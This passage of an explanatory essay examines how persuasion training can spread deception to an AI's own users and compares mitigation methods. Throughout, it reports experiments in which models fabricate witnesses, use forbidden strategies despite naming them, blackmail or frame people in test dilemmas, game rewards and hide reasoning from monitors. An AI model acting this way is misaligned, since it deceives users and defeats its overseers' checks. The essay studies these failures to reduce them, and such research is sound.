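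The same can happen to salespeople. In another experiment they cite, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They also cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into poorly performing funds that pay them commissions. The experiment suggests that the commission itself can change what an adviser believes, though people who already believe in a product may also be drawn to selling it.

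An AI agent could therefore mislead its user without intending to. Suppose it spends twenty messages telling a seller that a bicycle is worth only $35. If it then tells its user that $45 is a bad price, it may be repeating what it argued to the seller, and a test for lies might not detect the problem.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The threat of losing her licence may stop a lawyer from lying to a court, but a deployed model has no career to lose. Training can penalise manipulation only when the model attempts it and the grader notices. After release, regulators and courts can still punish the company, which then has to change the model. But misconduct can be hard to detect in both people and models. An opponent has every reason to expose a lawyer's lies in court, while a client she misleads in private may never find out.

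**Reputation.** Lawyers and salespeople have a reason to be honest because lawyers face the same judges and opponents again and shops need customers to return. A model may not remember its last conversation, but its developer has a reputation that one widely shared lie can damage. Researchers can also ask a model the same question 10,000 times, which isn't practical with a lawyer, so outsiders could learn much more about a model's honesty than about a lawyer's if they test for it.

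People who dislike arguing for causes they don't believe in can avoid becoming advocates. Fried's defence relies on this freedom, because he argues that we may give our concern to whomever we choose. This part of his argument doesn't apply to a model, which doesn't choose its developer's training tasks and usually doesn't choose its users. But a user can need someone on her side just as a client does, and that need is reason enough to let a model argue for her.

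Self-selection also makes human professions hard to study, because honest people may avoid dishonest jobs. With a model, researchers can train one copy to sell and leave an identical copy alone, so any difference between them must come from the training.

Lawyers have a life outside their role, among people who don't want to be cross-examined. The closest equivalent for a model is the rest of its training, in which it explains, summarises and answers questions without an opponent. A model has one advantage over the debaters, who still held their altered beliefs the next day. Persuading a thousand sellers won't change a model unless its developer trains it on those conversations or gives it access to them.

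The comparison with people is weakest because every copy of a model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Professional rules stop a lawyer from representing both sides of a lawsuit, but one model may be negotiating for a buyer, selling for a shop and advising a patient at the same moment. These conversations don't share information, but a bad habit the model picked up in negotiation training could appear with every user at once, whereas a bad habit a lawyer picks up in court harms her own clients.

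English law has traditionally dealt with a milder version of this problem by dividing the work between a solicitor, who advises the client, and a barrister, who argues in court. A developer could similarly advise the user with a separate model that never had negotiation training, rather than a fresh copy of the negotiator.

The division of duties by listener applies best to AI, because it depends on what each listener needs rather than on how lawyers think. A user needs a full account from her agent whether the agent is a person or a program. The experiments provide only hypotheses about AI, but both would be easy to repeat with models. Researchers could randomly assign a model to haggle for the buyer or the seller of the same bicycle, then ask it what the bicycle is worth. If the buyer's and seller's models gave different answers in the haggling conversation but not in a new one, the arguments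 in the context would be the cause. If a copy trained only as a buyer gave lower values than a copy without that training, even in a new conversation, the training would have changed how it advises people.

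## Training methods that keep the skill and restrain its use on users

A developer can try to teach a model different duties towards its users and the people it persuades on their behalf, as a lawyer learns different duties towards her client and her opponent. The developer can stop rewarding bad methods, present persuasion during training as something a user requested, or teach the model why manipulation is wrong. It can also tell the model to make only accurate claims, or keep the persuasive skill in a separate model or a removable part.

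Most of these methods have reduced deception or other bad behaviour in experiments. But no published study appears to have trained a model to persuade third parties, applied one of these methods, and then checked how the model treats a user who only wants information.

### Penalties for bad methods

Wei and colleagues ran the most thorough test of penalties in their courtroom game, where a reward for belief change alone had made fabrication several times more common. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the new reward was

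R = (juror's final belief − juror's starting belief) − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

Suppose an honest argument would move a stubborn juror's belief from 10% to 40%, for a reward of 0.3. An invented witness would move it to 60%, but the grader would catch the lie and subtract a 0.3 penalty. That leaves a reward of 0.2, so training discourages the lie. If the invented witness would instead move the juror to 80%, the reward after the same penalty would be 0.4. Training would then encourage the lie even though the grader caught it.

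The penalty also counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing all the false claims would remove this loophole, and the grader already lists them.

Before adding the penalty, the researchers tried teaching the models better methods without changing the reward. They gave the models definitions of 31 acceptable strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. In some runs, they also fine-tuned the models on 614 transcripts free of forbidden strategies, written either by the same small model or by the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. The definitions alone reduced the use of misaligned strategies by 6% to 14%, and adding the transcripts increased the reduction to 16% to 45%.

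These gains faded once the models were trained on belief change alone, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. Some models identified the forbidden strategies in their private reasoning, then used them anyway.

The penalty had a more lasting effect. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps with the penalty. All the models also had the definitions.

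| Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Rise in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

In the original runs, with no penalty or definitions, 100 training steps raised the persuasive effect by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Training with the penalty therefore made the models much less persuasive than training without it. Wei and colleagues think the models tried too few of the honest methods that work. Good examples nearly doubled the larger model's gain, which supports this explanation.

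Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, such as dictating what the juror should believe. Distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to reduce. Users need more protection from distortion, because they can often notice a pushy tone but not an invented figure.

The same model imposed the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutors may have learned to avoid detection. It is somewhat reassuring that human reviewers agreed with most of its judgments on a sample that included penalty-trained models. But the penalty covers only the strategies on the list. Priming, which the researchers define as using small cues that often work unconsciously, is classed as acceptable. Such cues can easily bypass a person's judgement, and a model could turn to them when other methods are penalized.

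Training the models to recognise fabrications barely helped, even though the researchers included subtle examples, such as real evidence with one detail changed.

The penalty's benefits carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, without further training in either. This suggests that restraint can spread between tasks much as fabrication did. But both tasks still involved persuasion, so a developer who wanted to protect users directly would have to add ordinary requests for help to the training and grade those conversations too.

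### A penalty for leaving people with false beliefs

A developer can score what the listener ends up believing instead of relying on a list. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called belief misalignment, which is the change in how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth from before the conversation to after it, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent.

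Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The seller says the neighbours all love having somewhere to park, and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 away from the truth. The measure penalises the seller for this increase even if the remark was true, in which case a check for false statements would miss it.

The researchers asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment matched their ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79.

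They then trained Llama-3.1-8B as a house seller in several ways:

| Version | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning for task reward only | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The last version's score was 77.6% lower than the standard model's. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance, though the reward fell by about a quarter, to 0.40. Training for task reward alone also ended at 0.40, so the drop may have come from the training method rather than the demand for honesty. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues looks like a good compromise, since it roughly halved the misalignment and kept almost all the reward.

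The measure adds up errors across all the facts, which could hide a lie. Suppose a buyer's beliefs about five features are each off by 0.5, for a total error of 2.5. The seller tells the truth about four features, reducing the error on each to 0.1, and lies about the garage, raising that error to 0.9. The total still falls to 1.3, which looks like an improvement. Full honesty would reduce it to 0.5 and so incur a smaller penalty, but the seller may still gain more by lying if the sale depends on the garage.

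Measuring belief misalignment also requires a known answer, so it wouldn't work for most political questions. It would suit an agent that reports back to its user after a negotiation, because the transcript shows what the seller offered. A developer could compare that offer with what the user believes after reading the report. Penalising the difference would directly discourage the agent from misleading its user. Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested their model only as a house seller, so this use remains untested.

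### Describing persuasion as requested

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, without changing the reward or the model's answers, then removes the instruction when people use the model. The method deliberately uses the same effect that made training on insecure code less harmful when users in the training examples had asked for it.

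In a simple experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When later prompted without that line, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general.

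They did the same with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment. The wording mattered for insecure code, where an instruction that described the hidden flaw worked but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Another paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it suppresses that behaviour afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before they train anything.

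In persuasion training, the right instruction depends on which side effect the developer wants to prevent. To prevent the model from arguing with users unasked, the developer could state in each training example that the user wants a one-sided case. That probably wouldn't help with lies in the training data, because the instruction doesn't mention lying. To inoculate against lying, the developer would have to tell the model during training that it may deceive people to win.

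#### Similar instructions can bring the behaviour back

A model trained with inoculation prompting tends to keep the trained behaviour but show it mainly when instructed to. This is a serious defect when the trait is something like malice, but it is partly what a developer wants for persuasion, since the model should use the skill when a user asks for an op-ed and not when she asks a question.

Instructions only loosely related to the training instruction can also bring the behaviour back. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that prompts sharing its structure or keywords could do this, even the reverse instruction, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". By analogy, a shop that tells its chatbot never to pressure customers might cause it to pressure them if the training instruction used similar words. Developers should test instructions like this before release.

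#### Use in reinforcement learning

The experiments with GPT-4.1 used only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, an instruction that permits bad behaviour can also make the model try it more often. A model playing a prosecutor will probably lie more if it is told that it may, and the reward will then reinforce the lies that work.

Recontextualisation, a related method from 2025, avoids this by using two instructions. The model writes its answer under an instruction that discourages bad behaviour, and is then trained on that answer as if the instruction had permitted bad behaviour. It therefore practises behaving well even when it is allowed not to. *Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that the approach can reduce specification gaming, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer intended.

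Anthropic found something similar when it trained on good answers that followed an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve a goal. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this training reduced later misbehaviour more because the instruction normally makes misbehaviour more likely.

Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation prompting also cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, where a model had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. That problem differs from persuasion, but of all these methods, inoculation prompting has come closest to the test users need, because researchers trained models on a narrow task and then asked them unrelated, ordinary questions. They would only have to replace the insecure code with persuasive arguments and count how often the model argues with a user who hasn't asked it to.

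### Teaching the reasons

Another approach is to give a model good reasons to be honest and hope it applies them in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which an assistant did the right thing, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used answers that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

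The best results came from training on conversations that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user asked for advice about a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. This dataset worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size made up of test-like dilemmas. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude compared each answer with the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

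The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

This approach is suited to protecting users because the best dataset consisted of users asking for advice. A developer could add cases about persuasion, such as a user selling a car who asks how to keep a buyer from noticing the rust. The assistant could explain why the buyer should know about it and how to argue honestly for a fair price. In another case, a user might ask the assistant to settle a question on which it had just written a one-sided essay. Kutasov and colleagues did not test persuasion, so nobody knows how well such examples would work.

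#### Will the lesson last?

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents and examples lasted through later reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that the effect of clean examples faded.

The later training probably explains the difference. Anthropic's tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they reinforced what the model had just learned, while the courtroom training rewarded any lie that convinced the juror. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting rewards that encourage bad behaviour. A developer who teaches a model honesty and then rewards it only for profit in negotiations should expect it to lose some of what it was taught.

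What a model learns in training may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also works at Anthropic and wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, so his caution deserves weight. Both accounts can be right, because a method can do well on several unfamiliar tests and still fail in many other situations.

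In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This matters for sales because many businesses give their chatbots their own names. A model that has learned how Claude should treat people might apply the lesson less reliably when a furniture shop calls it Max, so developers should test it under other names as well.

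A model's written reasoning may not show whether training has restrained its use of persuasion on users. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor what happens inside the model.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to make only accurate claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it.

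When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

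The instruction removed more than 60% of the harmful effect and hardly any of the useful one. This is partly because GPT-4o argued for the theory in only 85% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of the others, it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

But GPT-4o could still mislead people without lying, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points.

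An instruction to be accurate restrains a model less when it gives ordinary advice than when it argues for conspiracy theories. Fact-checking found that 91% of the participants' theories were false, so a model that kept to the facts soon ran short of arguments for them. But a model can say many true things in favour of a sponsored novel or a slightly overpriced flight. The chatbots that sold sponsored ebooks rarely made anything up, so an accuracy instruction would probably have changed their sales very little.

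The instruction may also work less well with other models. Abdulhai and colleagues told a large Llama model to be truthful when selling a house, and its belief misalignment was still 0.75, above the small model's 0.49. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors were told throughout training to be honest, but they learned to fabricate anyway. An instruction seems to help most when training hasn't rewarded the model for ignoring it.

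#### Accuracy without an instruction

An operator that wants to mislead its customers won't ask its chatbot to be accurate, so users are safer if the model stays accurate without being told to. Costello and colleagues tested whether four newer models would do this by telling them to argue for the theories and allowing them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
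|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, despite its instructions. So a developer can build a capable model that resists an operator's request to deceive people, although the study doesn't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to do this.

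Among the other three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. A developer that measured only false claims would have ranked it the safest of the three.

In all these conversations, the researchers told the model to persuade the participant. The experiments are good evidence about protecting people from a model with a hidden agenda, but they don't show whether an accuracy instruction would stop a persuasion-trained model from arguing when nobody has asked it to.

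### Keeping the skill in a separate part

A developer can avoid relying on the model's restraint by ensuring that the part that learns to persuade never advises the user. That part could be a second full model, but an adapter takes fewer resources. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

A developer can train an adapter to negotiate, then have the software load it when the agent talks to a seller and unload it before the agent reports to its user. When the agent reports, its weights are exactly the same as before the negotiation training, so a habit learned in that training can't reach the user through the weights. None of the other methods offers as strong a guarantee.

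The guarantee is limited because the adviser still reads a transcript full of bluffs and may repeat them. The adviser also keeps the persuasive skill that comes from general ability, which is most of the persuasive skill in leading models. And the software has to detect when a user who asked for a persuasive letter now wants impartial advice, and unload the adapter in time.

Hackenburg and colleagues' scoring model is already separate in this way, but it did little to make leading models more persuasive, so a company might prefer to train the skill into the weights.

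#### Putting the bad habit in the removable part

Riché and colleagues turn the idea around by using an adapter to hold the unwanted behaviour. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone.
2. Freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the task, from data that contains both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour.
3. Throw the first adapter away and release the model with only the second.

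The frozen adapter already produces the bad behaviour, so training pushes the second adapter less towards it. The method had almost no effect when random weights replaced the frozen adapter, so it depends on what that adapter has learned.

The researchers tried this in nine settings with models from several families. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting did, but the models also learned less of the intended behaviour. Variants that adjusted the adapter's influence during training kept more of the intended behaviour but suppressed the unwanted traits less. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

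Unlike inoculation prompting, the method works on behaviour that a model refuses to show when asked, such as hate speech. This would help with persuasion, because a model with good safety training might also refuse an instruction to manipulate people. The examples of bad behaviour also don't have to resemble the task, so a single adapter trained on manipulative replies might work for debate, haggling and sales training.

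The researchers also found no new hidden triggers left by the basic version, even with an automated search for prompts that brought out harmful answers, though they call the search weak evidence. They used only supervised fine-tuning, while the largest increases in fabrication came from reinforcement learning. One of the traits they wanted their models to keep was selling products, so they weren't trying to stop a model from selling to people who hadn't asked. The developer also has to build a component that makes a model manipulative, and someone could steal that component or load it by mistake.

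Anthropic has studied a more ambitious form of separation called modular pretraining. During a model's original training, it isolates knowledge that people could use for good or harm in modules that a developer can switch on or off. This seems a poor fit for persuasion, because persuasion relies on the same broad knowledge and fluent writing as everything else a model does.

### Choosing between the methods

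| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for listed methods | Less persuasive models, and grading every training conversation | Methods that aren't on the list, and lies that earn more than the penalty |
| Penalty for false beliefs | Training questions need known answers | One lie among many truths |
| Inoculation prompting | Very little | Later instructions that resemble the one used in training |
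| Teaching reasons | Careful writing and rewriting of examples | Unfamiliar situations, and later rewards for deception |
| Accuracy instruction | Very little | Misleading use of true facts, and operators that leave it out |
| Separate adviser or adapter | Extra software and memory | General persuasive skill, and bluffs in the transcript |

The best method depends on how people use the model. An agent that negotiates for a user and then reports back has two distinct jobs, so it makes sense to separate them. The developer could train the negotiating adapter with a penalty for every false claim, then have the original model write the report and check it against the transcript. This would protect the seller as well as the user.

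A general assistant can't separate persuasion from advice so neatly, because the same user may want an argument one moment and an honest opinion the next. Inoculation prompting is worth trying first for such an assistant because it takes little effort. Training on reasons could cover situations that no one thought to describe in an instruction. A penalty in ordinary conversations could counter any later reward for winning users over.

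Researchers could compare the methods fairly by giving several copies of a model the same persuasion training, each with a different safeguard, and keeping one copy without any. They would measure how accurately each copy reports on a negotiation, how often it argues with users unasked and whether it gives the best objection to its own advice. They should also keep some tests secret from whoever designs the training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas that closely resembled their test, it did better on the test but no better on a separate audit of its behaviour.
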